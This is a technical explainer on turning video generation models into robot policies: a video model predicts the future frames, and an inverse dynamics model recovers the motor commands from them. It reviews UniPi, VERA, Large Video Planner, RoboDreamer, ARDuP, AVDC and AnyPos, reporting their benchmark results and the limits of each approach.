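# Video prediction models turned into robot policies through inverse dynamics

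## What it means to get robot actions out of a predicted video

Some robot control systems generate a short video of the robot doing a task, then compute the motor commands that would make the robot move as it does in the video. A generative model of the kind that turns text prompts into film clips produces the video, and a second, usually much smaller network trained on recordings of the robot computes the commands. Du, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave the approach its modern form with UniPi, a system they described in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*. The approach has since become one of the main ways to build general-purpose robot controllers.

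*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents VERA, a system that turns predicted video into robot actions. If a robot arm had a cup and a plate in front of it and the instruction "put the cup on the plate", VERA would work roughly as follows. Two fixed cameras and one on the wrist supply pictures, which the software joins side by side into one wide image. A video model with 14 billion parameters receives the last 21 of these images and the instruction, and generates the next 16, in which the gripper moves toward the cup. The controller keeps only the first four. A second network compares each frame with the one before it and outputs the command that would move the arm from the earlier pose to the later one, here a small displacement of the gripper plus an open-or-close value. The arm executes those commands, the cameras take new pictures, and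 the cycle repeats until the cup is on the plate.

The video model never outputs a motor command, and the second network never receives the instruction.

Other systems check the cameras less often. *Vidar* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2025) generates the whole video once, 60 frames covering 7.5 seconds of motion, and the robot then performs all of that motion. Generating the video takes about 25 seconds on eight data-centre GPUs.

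### The vocabulary

A policy is a rule that maps what a robot observes, and usually an instruction, to its next actions. The two-network pipeline above, taken as a whole, is a policy. An action is one command in the format the robot accepts. For the two-armed robot in *AnyPos*, by Tan, Feng and colleagues (2025), an action is a list of 14 numbers: six joint positions and one gripper value for each arm. An embodiment is a particular robot body with its joints, gripper, cameras and command format. The robotic hand in the VERA experiments takes 16 joint targets, so neither robot can use the other's commands. Most current policies predict a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, and the robot executes it before predicting again, because this makes motion smoother and gives small errors fewer chances to accumulate.

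A forward dynamics model takes the current observation and an action and predicts the next observation. An inverse dynamics model, or IDM, takes frames from before and after a change and outputs the action that would cause it. *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) writes the forward model as $\hat{o}_{t+1} = \mathcal{F}(o_t, a_t)$ and the inverse model as $\hat{a}_t = \mathcal{D}(o_t, o_{t+1})$.

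*World Model for Robot Learning*, a survey by Hou, Li and colleagues, relates these pieces through a single joint distribution over everything the cameras will record and everything the robot will do, given the current frame and the instruction. Each type of model estimates something different about that distribution.

| Model | Given | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | current frame, instruction | actions |
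| Video planner | current frame, instruction | future frames |
| Forward dynamics model | current frame, actions | future frames |
| Inverse dynamics model | current and future frames | actions |

The joint distribution over videos and actions is an idealisation. In practice, different teams train the video model and the inverse dynamics model on different data, and nothing ensures that the two models are consistent. The video model can generate frames that no action would produce.

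"Inverse dynamics" also has an older meaning in engineering, which *CF-JEPA* (2026), a paper on learned world models, sets beside the newer one: computing the forces or torques that produce a given reference trajectory. For a robot arm the textbook equation is

$$\tau = M(q)\,\ddot{q} + C(q,\dot{q})\,\dot{q} + g(q)$$

where $q$ holds the joint angles, $M$ describes the arm's inertia, $C$ covers the forces that depend on velocity, $g$ is gravity and $\tau$ is the list of torques. Whoever knows the arm's masses and the desired motion can solve this exactly.

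A learned IDM, like classical inverse dynamics, infers cause from motion, but the two have little else in common. The learned model takes pixels as input, contains no explicit masses, and outputs whatever commands the robot accepts, often a target position for each joint, which a low-level controller on the robot then converts into torques. *EVA* (2026), for example, plots six joint-position commands and one gripper command recovered from generated frames. "Inverse dynamics" is close to a misnomer for such robots, because if the command is simply the next pose, the network only has to recognise a pose in an image. Tan and colleagues therefore let their IDM work from a single frame when the whole arm is visible.

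### Splitting the policy in two

The formal basis of the approach is a factorisation, which Tan and colleagues write out in full. Let $x_0$ be the current frame, $\ell$ the instruction, $x_1,\dots,x_k$ a possible future and $a_i$ the action that leads from frame $x_{i-1}$ to frame $x_i$. Then

$$p(a_{1:k} \mid x_0, \ell) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x_{1:k}\,\sim\,p(x_{1:k}\mid x_0,\ell)}\left[\;\prod_{i=1}^{k} p(a_i \mid x_{i-1}, x_i)\right]$$

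The left side is the policy. To compute the right side, one draws a future that fits the instruction, works out how probable each action is for each adjacent pair of frames, multiplies these probabilities along the sequence, and averages over futures. Real systems skip the averaging and use one future. Feng and colleagues generate three candidates and have a vision-language model pick the best.

Only the distribution over futures depends on the instruction. The term inside the product does not contain $\ell$, which is why Tan and colleagues call it "task-agnostic". For example, moving the gripper five centimetres to the left takes the same command whether it holds a cup or a sponge. This term does depend on the embodiment. *AMPLIFY* (2025) calls its version, which decodes predicted motion rather than finished frames, a "general reference follower", and it can be trained on recordings of any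 interaction, with or without a goal. The distribution over futures also depends on the embodiment, because the generated frames need to show the right robot.

When is the split valid? One part of it always holds. By the rules of probability,

$$p(a_{1:k} \mid x_0, \ell) = \int p(x_{1:k} \mid x_0, \ell)\; p(a_{1:k} \mid x_{0:k}, \ell)\; dx_{1:k}$$

for any robot and any task. Getting from here to the factorisation takes two further moves, and both can fail.

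The first is deleting $\ell$ from the second term, which is safe if the frames already contain everything the instruction could add about the action. A gentle grip on an egg and a crushing one can look identical until the shell breaks, so the word "gently" in an instruction can carry information about the action that the frames lack. Li and colleagues list the inability to reason about force from colour images alone among VERA's limits.

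The second step splits the sequence into adjacent pairs, which assumes that two neighbouring frames contain all the available evidence about the action between them. This assumption is easy to satisfy for position commands, and two frames are enough in principle for velocity commands. It is harder to satisfy for torque commands, because torque determines acceleration, and two still images are not enough to work out an acceleration.

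Even when the factorisation is valid, it may not yield a unique action. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) states the assumption behind much work of this type, which is that the transition function is injective, so no two combinations of state and action lead to the same next state. Recovering an action from a known starting frame requires only that different actions from that frame have visibly different results. Robots violate even this weaker assumption, because once a gripper has closed on a cup, the commands "close" and "close harder" produce the same next frame. *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that an inverse dynamics model (IDM) needs either an output distribution with several peaks or an explicit rule for choosing among the compatible actions.

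This ambiguity is harmless when two commands have the same effect, but it causes failures when they differ in something the camera missed, such as grip force, because the cup then slips a second later. A related problem appears when the picture changes for reasons unrelated to the command. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) models each visual change as the combined result of the robot's action and uncontrolled sources, including camera motion, moving distractors and background dynamics. It argues that the true action generally can't be identified from frames alone. Its setting is harder than the usual one because its model trains without action labels, whereas an ordinary IDM trains on frames paired with the commands that produced them. Those labels help a great deal, but they can't recover information that is missing from the image.

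The formula refers to the true distribution of futures, meaning the frames that a competent operator's work would produce. In practice, a video generator only approximates this distribution, and an IDM returns a command for every pair of frames it receives, including pairs that no robot could produce.

### Why researchers want the split

The main attraction of separating video prediction from the IDM is that the part that has to understand instructions can learn from video without action labels, and only the IDM needs recorded commands. A policy trained in one piece needs the scarcest kind of data, examples that contain the instruction, the images and the actions together. Feng and colleagues put collections of robot demonstrations by humans at tens to hundreds of hours, compared with hundreds of thousands of hours for internet video collections. Demonstrations are also tied to the hardware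 that recorded them.

*On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) argues that an inverse dynamics model (IDM) needs comparatively few action-labeled examples because the function from two adjacent states to an action is often simpler than the expert's policy. A simpler function can be learned with a smaller class of models, which reduces variance on the same data without adding bias. In the mazes the paper examines, moving to the cell on the right always takes the action "right", while choosing which cell to enter next requires knowing the walls and the exit. The function may not be simpler in every task, though, and a 16-joint hand turning a cube is a much harder case than a maze.

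Researchers have also used the same asymmetry to label video for training policies. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes how the Video PreTraining project trained an IDM on a small set of Minecraft recordings with known key presses, then used it to label a much larger set of internet videos. A policy trained on the labeled videos could mine diamonds.

Using a video generator reduces the robot data a builder needs by less than the contrast between web video and demonstrations suggests, because the generator must also be trained on robot data. Feng and colleagues adapted theirs on 746,533 robot episodes before fine-tuning it for the target machine, and Li and colleagues used 39,816 trajectories for their arm. The last stage does need little data. For a robot absent from the earlier data, Feng and colleagues needed only 20 minutes of human demonstrations, 232 episodes across 81 tasks, to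 fine-tune the video model and train the inverse dynamics model.

The usual competitor is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which learns the left side of the factorisation directly, without predicting future frames. To build one, developers take a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text to answer in language, add an output for actions, and train it on robot demonstrations. Pretraining teaches the network what a cup is and what "on the plate" means, but it still has to learn from robot data how to turn those words into motion. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* calls this shortfall the grounding gap. Video models appear to have an advantage here because their training clips already pair descriptions with hands reaching and objects moving. NVIDIA's article presents that advantage as a hypothesis not yet tested in clean matched comparisons, and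 Hou and colleagues also treat it as an open empirical question. World action models combine elements of both designs by training one network to predict both future frames and actions.

### How the generator makes a video

Current video generators turn random noise into video by repeated small corrections. In the flow-matching version, which both *EVA* and *Vidar* use, training takes a real video $z_1$, a block of pure noise $z_0$ of the same size, and a mixture of the two, $z_s = (1-s)z_0 + s z_1$, with $s$ between 0 and 1. The network $u_\theta$ receives the mixture and has to predict the direction from the noise to the video:

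$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| u_\theta(z_s, s, c) - (z_1 - z_0) \big\|^2$$

To generate a new video, the software starts from fresh noise, runs the network, changes the noise slightly in the predicted direction, and runs the network again on the result. Each pass is called a denoising step, and VERA takes 40 for every stretch of video. Diffusion models, the older, related type that UniPi used, mix in the noise on a different schedule and learn to reverse the process, but they also turn noise into a picture in steps.

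At the first step, the input is pure noise with no information about any particular video, so the best prediction points toward the average of all videos that fit the request. Taking a single large step therefore produces a blurry video, and the model needs the later steps to settle on one future.

Here $c$ is the conditioning, the inputs that guide which video the network makes. For a robot, these are the instruction and one or more current frames, so that the video begins with the actual table and cup. VERA keeps the representation of the observed frames fixed and denoises only what comes after.

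Most of these models work on latents, a smaller array of numbers, rather than on pixels. A separate network, a variational autoencoder, compresses the video into latents, and a matching decoder turns them back into frames. In the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2, the compression is fourfold in time and sixteenfold along each side of the image, so one latent position covers 1,024 pixel positions. This makes generation computationally practical, but a fingertip a few pixels wide shares its latent position with whatever is around it.

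Wan2.2 is an openly available video generator that many robotics groups use as their starting point. Cosmos is NVIDIA's family of models for physical AI, including video predictors that developers can adapt to robots. Many of the published success rates come from three simulated benchmarks. LIBERO is a set of manipulation tasks for studying how well skills carry over from one task to another. LIBERO-Plus varies LIBERO's backgrounds, lighting, instructions, image noise, object layouts, camera positions and robot starting poses. RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 tasks for two-armed robots, in both clean and randomised scenes.

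Du and colleagues describe the generated frames as depicting "planned actions", which suggests that the video already contains the complete plan and the inverse dynamics model (IDM) only converts it into robot actions. But much of the robot's competence may instead come from the robot recordings, the IDM and the repeated checks against the cameras.

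## Generating a video of the task from an instruction and a first frame

UniPi's main experiment removes one of these other sources of competence, the repeated checks. The planner generated the whole video from one picture of the scene, and the simulated robot then carried out every recovered command without taking another picture. Du and colleagues ran the robot this way, known as open loop, to save computation, but it also meant that nothing could correct a bad video along the way.

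### Text in place of reward

Reinforcement learning normally describes a task as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward, which is a number that scores the outcome. Du and colleagues objected that this ties the learner to one machine and one job. Robots with different joints have different states and actions, and someone has to write a new reward function for every task. Their replacement, the unified predictive decision process, contains neither actions nor rewards:

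$$\mathcal{G} = \langle \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{C}, H, \rho \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible images, $\mathcal{C}$ the set of possible instructions and $H$ the number of frames to generate. The last item, $\rho(x_{1:H} \mid x_0, \ell)$, is a video generator conditioned on the current frame $x_0$ and the instruction $\ell$. The instruction takes the place of the reward, and a separate model infers the actions afterwards.

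A learner can use a reward function to compare two attempts and so become better than its teachers, but an instruction alone doesn't provide that comparison. A video generator only learns which videos tend to follow a given first frame and instruction. Du and colleagues describe the process as "directly outputting an optimal trajectory", but the training loss doesn't measure optimality. In their simulated experiments, a scripted program made the demonstrations, so likely videos also showed the task done well.

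### Keeping the video tied to the scene

A robot needs a video that begins with the table in front of it and keeps the objects where they are, but an ordinary text-to-video model invents its own scene. The easy solution is to train a generator without a first frame as input, then overwrite the first frame of its video with the camera picture during sampling. Du and colleagues tried this, but later frames drifted away from the real scene, so they trained the generator with the first frame as an explicit input.

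The software also tiles the observed first frame across time by attaching a copy of it to each noisy frame at every denoising step, so the network has the original scene available when it cleans up frame 9 or frame 15.

Two models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, then generate the video from coarse to fine in time. The first produces ten frames of 48 by 64 pixels, spaced eight simulation steps apart. The second fills the gaps to make twenty frames spaced four steps apart. This coarse-to-fine approach comes from classical planning, where a program often finds a rough route before working out the details.

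To make the video follow its inputs more closely, UniPi uses classifier-free guidance, a standard technique in image generation. The network $s$ predicts how to denoise the video $\tau_k$ at noise level $k$ twice, once with the instruction and frame and once without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{s} = (1+\omega)\, s(\tau_k, k \mid \ell, x_0) - \omega\, s(\tau_k, k)$$

A larger $\omega$ pushes the result further from a generic video and closer to the one requested.

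Du and colleagues measured what each component added, using instructions the model had seen in training. The numbers are percentages of tasks completed.

| Components | Place a block | Place it in relation to another |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 13.2 | 12.4 |
| First frame as input | 52.4 | 34.7 |
| First frame and tiling | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| First frame, tiling and coarse-to-fine | 59.1 | 53.2 |

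Most of the improvement comes from giving the generator an image of the actual scene. Tiling barely matters for simple placement. Coarse-to-fine generation adds almost 14 points on the relational tasks, where the robot must position one block correctly relative to another.

A user can also steer the video during sampling, without retraining, by multiplying the generator's distribution by a constraint $h$:

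$$p(\tau) \;\propto\; \rho(\tau \mid x_0, \ell)\, h(\tau)$$

The constraint can be a classifier that scores images, or a specific image that must appear in the video. Du and colleagues used an intermediate image to choose which block the robot would move. They showed this as an illustration and gave no success rate.

### What the block experiment tested

In the main experiment, a simulated arm had to follow instructions such as "put a red block right of a cyan block". All the blocks started white, so the arm had to pick one up, put it in a bowl that painted it the right colour, and then put it in the right place. Du and colleagues trained the generator on 200,000 videos from the scripted program, using 70% of the instructions and holding out the other 30%. They randomised the positions of the objects every time.

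| Tasks completed (%) | Seen, place | Seen, relation | Unseen, place | Unseen, relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 19.4 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| UniPi | 59.1 | 53.2 | 60.1 | 46.1 |

UniPi's lead is large, and its score hardly drops on unseen instructions. This was a striking result in 2023, but the unseen instructions recombine colours and relations that the generator had already met, so the test provides little evidence about new kinds of movement. The baselines also had less data to learn from, because only part of the video collection came with action labels and policies that imitate actions could not use the rest. Du and colleagues trained their IDM on 20,000 labelled videos. Some of UniPi's lead may therefore come from the extra unlabelled data, which is a real advantage of the method but a different one from planning better.

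Model size probably isn't the main explanation, because the baseline that scored 9.6% used a network much like UniPi's to generate joint commands instead of images. Size could still contribute, since the transformer baselines followed a 10-million-parameter design.

The experiment left out most of the physical difficulty. When the robot switched on its "contact" command, the simulator attached the nearest block to the gripper, so a slightly misplaced grasp still worked and nothing could slip. Another experiment, with the same contact command, trained models on ten tasks from CLIPort, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with written instructions, and tested them on three others. UniPi's success rates on those three tasks were 51.6%, 75.5% and 45.7%, against 14.8%, 21.7% and 10.5% for the best baselines.

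Du and colleagues used footage of a real robot only to test the generator. They pretrained it on 14 million captioned videos and a much larger set of captioned images, then fine-tuned it on part of a set of 7,200 robot clips. They trained a classifier to classify whether the task was done from the last frame of each generated video. Pretraining raised the success rate from 72.6% to 77.1%. No robot carried out the generated motions, and because the classifier sees only the last frame, it can't detect impossible motion earlier in the video, such as a cup passing through a table.

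### How builders make planners now

Most developers now further train a pretrained video generator such as Wan, without action labels, on video of robots or people at work. The adapted generator usually receives several recent frames, because a single frame doesn't show whether the gripper is moving or what it has just done. It may also receive several camera views, as VERA's does. It usually generates a short continuation, because a longer one takes more memory and is harder to predict accurately.

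Pretrained weights make a large difference to how well the model predicts video. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* reports the error of VERA's planner on held-out robot video. The 14-billion-parameter network had an error of 0.40 when trained from random weights on the robot footage alone, 0.13 when it started from Wan, and 0.10 when it started from Large Video Planner, a version of Wan already adapted to manipulation scenes. Some of these runs stopped early, so the exact ratios are not reliable, but early stopping is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.40 and 0.13.

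The prediction error also depended on the cameras. It was 0.11 with two fixed cameras and 0.61 with the wrist camera alone, because a narrow view that moves with the arm gives the network little information about the rest of the scene. Adding the wrist camera to the two fixed ones raised the error slightly, to 0.13, but VERA keeps the wrist camera because it shows the moment of contact up close. That is reasonable, since the planner with the lowest prediction error isn't necessarily the one a robot should use.

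### Large Video Planner

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough recent attempt to build a general video planner in *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control*. They started from the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 and trained it for about 14 days on 128 H100 GPUs.

Chen and colleagues' dataset has 1.4 million short clips from eight public sources. More than three quarters of the clips come from four robot datasets, including 863,000 from AgiBot-World, although the paper calls the dataset internet-scale. The rest are 196,000 web clips, counted after filtering, and about 139,000 clips from three collections of people handling objects. The researchers changed these proportions for training so that the largest source would not dominate.

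Much of the work was cleaning the data. Remote-controlled robots move much more slowly than people, so Chen and colleagues sped up or resampled the robot clips until each action took about as long as it would take a person. They cut every clip to three seconds at 16 frames per second. They discarded failed attempts, clips with a fast-moving camera, and clips whose first frame showed no hand or gripper. Many robot datasets have captions as uninformative as "pick", so they had Gemini, Google's language model, write two to five descriptions of the action in each clip.

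Chen and colleagues also changed how the generator uses earlier frames. During training, they split each clip at a random point into a history of up to six latent frames (about 24 ordinary ones) and a future, and add a different amount of noise to each part. Half the time, they leave the history clean. This teaches one network to continue from a single picture or a stretch of video, and to work from imperfect earlier frames. At sampling time, they apply classifier-free guidance to the history, exaggerating the difference between predictions made with and without the earlier frames. This keeps the video closer to the real scene and lets the model extend its own output into a task with several stages.

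Chen and colleagues tested it on tasks proposed by volunteers, who photographed a hand near an object in their surroundings and wrote down a short task, such as flushing a toilet or tearing tape. Other annotators cut about 200 proposals to 100, removing blurry photos and the tabletop pick-and-push tasks that robot datasets already cover. Each model generated four videos per task, and outside raters judged them. A "task complete" rating required the right contact, the right final state and a plausible motion between them, but allowed small physical errors. A "perfect" rating allowed no visible errors.

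| Model | Correct contact (%) | Task complete (%) | Task complete, best of four (%) | Perfect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Video Planner | 87.3 | 59.3 | 82.0 | 44.0 |
| Wan 2.1 | 83.9 | 39.3 | 76.0 | 20.5 |
| Hunyuan | 68.7 | 13.5 | 42.0 | 7.2 |
| Cosmos-Predict 2 | 45.3 | 7.5 | 24.0 | 2.5 |

The unadapted Wan touches the right object almost as often as the adapted model does. Given four attempts, it produces at least one complete video for 76% of the tasks, six points below the adapted model. So adaptation seems to have helped more by making the generator much more reliable at tasks Wan could sometimes depict than by adding tasks it couldn't depict at all. This is fairly good evidence that a general video generator contains knowledge of how everyday tasks are done. However, the videos show human hands, and the raters did not have to judge whether a robot could follow the motions.

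In a separate test, Chen and colleagues had the planner generate a video of a human hand doing the task. Existing software then estimated the hand's position in three dimensions and converted it into joint angles for a robot. With a five-fingered robotic hand on a humanoid, the system succeeded in 34 of 60 trials across eight tasks. It swept a tennis ball into a bucket in all five attempts and wiped a table in eight of ten, but opened a box in only two of ten.

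With a simple two-finger gripper, the video-based system succeeded in 14 of 40 ordinary trials and 13 of 40 with unfamiliar objects or scenes. The VLA π0 succeeded in 5 and 1, and another VLA, OpenVLA, in none. Both VLAs ran as released, without fine-tuning for the setup, so the comparison is of out-of-the-box performance. The gripper results also depended on a separate program, GraspNet, to propose the grasp, because a human grasp doesn't determine how two metal fingers should close. Each video took several minutes to generate on one GPU, and the robot followed it open loop.

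### When the generator draws the wrong thing

Even the best model in that test fails to complete the task in four out of ten videos. In some of these failures, the generator produces a plausible video of a different task. Two papers from 2024 proposed fixes for this problem and tested them on generators smaller than today's.

Zhou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *RoboDreamer*, started from an instruction to move a Pepsi can near a plastic bottle, for which an earlier model generated a video of the can ending up beside a green can. They put such errors down to instructions that differ from those in the training data. A robot dataset may contain plenty of examples of moving the Pepsi can and plenty of things placed near the bottle, without ever containing both at once. RoboDreamer uses a parser to split the instruction into a verb phrase and a phrase about position, such as "place water bottle"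 and "into bottom drawer". It then treats the distribution over videos as a product, with one factor for each of the $N$ phrases $l_i$:

$$p_\theta(\tau \mid \ell) \;\propto\; \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(\tau \mid l_i)^{1/N}$$

A product is small if any factor is small, so a video has to fit both phrases to be likely. In a diffusion model, the network makes a separate denoising prediction for each phrase, and the sampler combines the predictions at every step. Training uses random subsets of the phrases so that the network also learns what each phrase means alone.

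Zhou and colleagues trained the model on about 70,000 demonstrations of some 500 tasks and had people judge whether the generated videos completed the instruction. On unseen instructions, 81.3% of the videos did, compared with 68.8% for the same model without the parsing. The gain was smaller on seen instructions, from 85.5% to 90.1%, as one would expect if the method helps mainly with new combinations. The sample was small, about 128 videos. Adding a picture of the goal raised the score on unseen instructions to 95.8%, but that picture was the last frame of the real recording, so it showed the generator where everything should end up.

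On six simulated tasks in RLBench, a robot benchmark, Zhou and colleagues measured an average success rate of 49.3%, compared with 41.0% for a version of UniPi. Multiplying the phrases' distributions guarantees only that the model combines the phrases. There may be no good video where the distributions overlap, so their claim that the product generalises perfectly as long as each phrase is familiar is too strong. The model also did poorly on many real-world pictures they tried, which they blamed on the lack of variety in robot datasets.

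The generated video can also show the robot acting in the wrong place. *ARDuP* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the task calls for the white block, but the generated robot picks up the purple one, which turns white a few frames later. The training loss encourages such mistakes because it treats all pixels alike, and a recoloured block matches most of the target video as well as the right block would. An IDM given these frames would send the arm to the wrong place.

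ARDuP predicts the region to act on before it generates the video. To get training examples without manual labelling, ARDuP tracks a grid of points through each recorded video, keeps the points that move, and uses a segmentation model to outline the objects they belong to. A diffusion model learns to predict this region from the first frame and the instruction. The video generator then receives the predicted region as an extra input for every frame.

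ARDuP succeeded 86.7%, 69.0% and 46.6% of the time on the three CLIPort test tasks, compared with 65.4%, 51.8% and 30.9% for Huang and colleagues' reproduction of UniPi. Most of that lead does not come from the region. Their generator scored 83.4%, 67.7% and 38.0% without it, so the region added only 3.3, 1.3 and 8.6 points. The reproduction's scores also differ from those Du and colleagues published for UniPi by 14 to 24 points, some higher and some lower. Against the published scores, ARDuP would lose on one task and roughly tie on another. Differences in training data may explain the discrepancy, which is a good reason not to compare success rates across papers from this period.

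Giving the generator the true region instead of a predicted one raised success to 100% on the first task and to 92.1% and 62.8% on the other two. The generator could already depict the movement but had trouble linking the words to the right object.

### What internet video supplies and what robot video must add

Internet video mainly supplies variety, with more objects, rooms and ways of moving than any robot dataset contains. Some of the clearest measurements of the effect of pretraining come from related designs that predict actions and video in one network, or predict motion without finished frames, so they are stronger evidence about pretraining than about separate planners. *Learning Physics from Pretrained Video Models* (2026) trained the same network with and without pretrained video weights and found a difference of 13.2 percentage points on one set of LIBERO tasks. *JoyAI-RA 0.5*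 (2026) kept the robot data fixed and varied only the amount of first-person human video. Scores rose with every increase, reaching 97.5 on seen tasks and 72.4 on unseen ones at the full 53,000 hours.

Human video can even be better than robot video for pretraining. *Future Optical Flow Prediction Improves Robot Control & Video Generation* (2026) compared pretraining on human activity clips with pretraining on DROID, a large robot dataset, for the same number of steps. The model pretrained on human clips scored 0.35 higher, which the paper attributes to robots in DROID moving in fewer different ways than people do. Without any video pretraining, the full model's score fell by 0.48, to 3.91.

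The video model still needs robot footage, because its frames have to show the right arm from the right camera, moving at a speed the arm can manage. Otherwise, the IDM will get frames unlike those it was trained on. *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026), which learns compact codes for motion from video, found that policies trained on human demonstrations alone succeeded only about 20% of the time on a real robot. In its scaling test, adding five demonstrations on the target robot raised success from 26% to 42% with human video and from 6% to 23% without it. The gains are nearly identical, so in this test human video raised the starting success rate but didn't reduce the need for robot demonstrations.

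The amount of robot footage needed depends on the task, and the lowest estimates come from people with a commercial interest. Rhoda AI, a robotics company, pretrains on hundreds of millions of videos and then trains on a smaller set of robot data, according to The Robot Report. *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners*, a RoboPapers podcast episode with the company's team, reports that a new task can require as little as 20 hours of robot data. Smaller-scale academic work also suggests that limited robot data can be enough. *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge* (2025) adapted internet video models with a small number of clips from two simulated environments and used them for tasks those clips didn't show. *Video Generators are Robot Policies* (2025) found that video without action labels was especially helpful on new tasks, and that the robot's success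 depended closely on the quality of the generated video.

Too much training on a small robot dataset can undo the benefit of pretraining on video. In *Surgical WAM* (2026), a network pretrained on video without action labels reached 86% success after 80,000 steps of training on robot demonstrations, while the same network without pretraining needed 160,000 steps to reach 79%. The pretrained network got worse with further training, which the paper attributes to overfitting that gradually erased what the network had learned from video.

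Shen and Xu (2026), two of the developers of the robot model LingBot-VA 2.0, argue that generators built for digital content are "inherently inadequate for physical environments", and their team designed a model for robots from the start. The measurements from VERA don't refute them, because the network that began from random weights learned only from robot clips. A purpose-built model trained on as much video as Wan might do better than either that network or the one adapted from Wan. For a team without the resources for that much training, adapting an existing generator is still the obvious choice.

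## Recovering motor commands from the frames: inverse dynamics models

Learned inverse dynamics models (IDMs) are older than the video generators that now supply their input. Agrawal, Nair and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Poke by Poking*, had a Baxter robot poke 16 objects on a table more than 100,000 times over 400 hours, with no goal, and trained a network to infer each poke from the images before and after it. To move an object, they gave the network an image of the object in its new place and had the robot carry out the inferred poke, repeating the process for up to ten pokes. *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018) used an IDM to learn from demonstrations that lack actions: the agent explores on its own to learn the IDM, uses it to infer the expert's actions, then imitates them. A survey, *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019), describes several related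 methods, some of which work directly on pixels. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, used an IDM on a huge collection of online Minecraft videos. Inferring a player's actions is easier than choosing them because an IDM can use later frames, which a policy can't, as *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) points out. When a robot uses a video planner, its IDM can also use later frames, because the planner generates them.

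### Regressing the action from two frames

UniPi uses the simplest kind of IDM, trained only to reduce the difference between its output and the command the robot actually received. A common version puts a few fully connected layers on top of ResNet, a standard image-recognition network. Building one requires only frames paired with commands, without a model of the arm or tracking software.

The design assumes that the two frames are always the same distance apart in time. This assumption failed when Ko, Mao and colleagues (2023) built a UniPi-style baseline for *Learning to Act from Actionless Videos through Dense Correspondences*. The number of robot steps between two generated frames varied from one episode to another, so they added an output to the IDM that signals when to move on to the next frame.

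Training with squared error also pushes the model to predict the average of all the actions that fit the two frames, $\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid o_t, o_{t+1}]$, which is a poor prediction when those actions are far apart. Agrawal and colleagues gave the example of an object that shifts in the image because either the arm moved it or the robot itself moved. An action halfway between the two does neither properly. They avoided averaging by describing each poke by a location on a 20 by 20 grid, one of 36 angles and one of 11 lengths, and having the network predict a probability for every option.

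The most serious problem in practice is that a network this flexible can memorise its training images. Feng and colleagues trained a ResNet on 20 minutes of demonstrations for their two-armed robot. It predicted the action accurately enough on 99.9% of the training frames but only 24.3% of the test frames. The other designs all either restrict what the network can learn or remove the learning altogether.

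### Tracking the object instead of the robot

Ko and colleagues used no action labels. Their system, AVDC (Actions from Video Dense Correspondences), computes how the object in the generated video moves, then uses ordinary robotics software to move the real object the same way.

The generator makes eight future frames. An existing network estimates the optical flow between neighbouring frames, meaning where each pixel of one frame goes in the next. A segmentation model, or a person, picks out the pixels that belong to the object. A depth camera has measured how far away those points were in the first, real frame, so the software knows their positions $x_i$ in three dimensions. It then looks for the rigid motion $T_t$, a rotation plus a shift, that would put the points where the optical flow says they are at time $t$:

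$$T_t = \arg\min_{T} \sum_i \big\|\, p_t^i - \pi(K\,T\,x_i) \,\big\|^2$$

Here $p_t^i$ is the tracked pixel, $K$ describes the camera's lens and $\pi$ divides by depth to get a position in the image. Only the first frame needs a depth measurement, because the object is rigid and $T_t$ determines the depth of each of its points in later frames. The generator can therefore train on colour video without depth.

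If the robot can grasp the object, the software samples a grasp at random and applies the sequence of motions to it, which gives the path of the gripper. For an object like a door, it samples a contact point and pushes. For a robot that drives through a room, it reverses the calculation, because any apparent motion in a static scene must come from the camera.

The method doesn't depend on which body appears in the video, so the demonstrator can be a person. In one experiment, Ko and colleagues trained the system on 195 videos of people pushing objects. The method assumes that objects are rigid, so it can't handle tasks such as folding a shirt. Errors in the video and in the flow add up over the frames, so the system generates a new video if the robot has moved less than a millimetre in 15 steps and hasn't finished the task.

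AVDC also gets only part of the robot's behavior from the video. A sampler chooses the grasp and a controller determines the arm's path, so a successful run is evidence that the video showed the object moving to the right place, but not that it showed a usable grasp.

### Reading the arm's position off a single frame

Tan and colleagues took the opposite approach with AnyPos, which tracks the arms and ignores the object. The robot takes position commands, so the IDM only has to estimate the arms' pose from an image.

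Reading the pose precisely enough is hard because a small error in a joint near the shoulder becomes a large one at the gripper. Tan and colleagues count a prediction as correct only if every arm joint is within 0.06 on a scale of 3.0 units and each gripper is within 0.5. They changed the usual network in two ways. First, they split the picture into left-arm and right-arm parts and estimate each arm separately, because a network that estimated the left arm's joints from the whole picture also responded strongly to the right arm. Second, they use a decoder whose filters work at several scales, bend to follow the arm and pool information along several directions. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on human-operated tasks with skills and objects absent from training.

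| Image network and decoder | Arms together | Arms separated |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, plain decoder | 5.8 | 22.2 |
| DINOv2, plain decoder | 24.0 | 36.2 |
| DINOv2, direction-aware decoder | 34.6 | 57.1 |

DINOv2 is a network pretrained on a very large set of unlabelled images. Replacing ResNet with DINOv2, separating the arms and changing the decoder each help by a similar amount. Every row and column improves, so the result doesn't depend on one particular combination.

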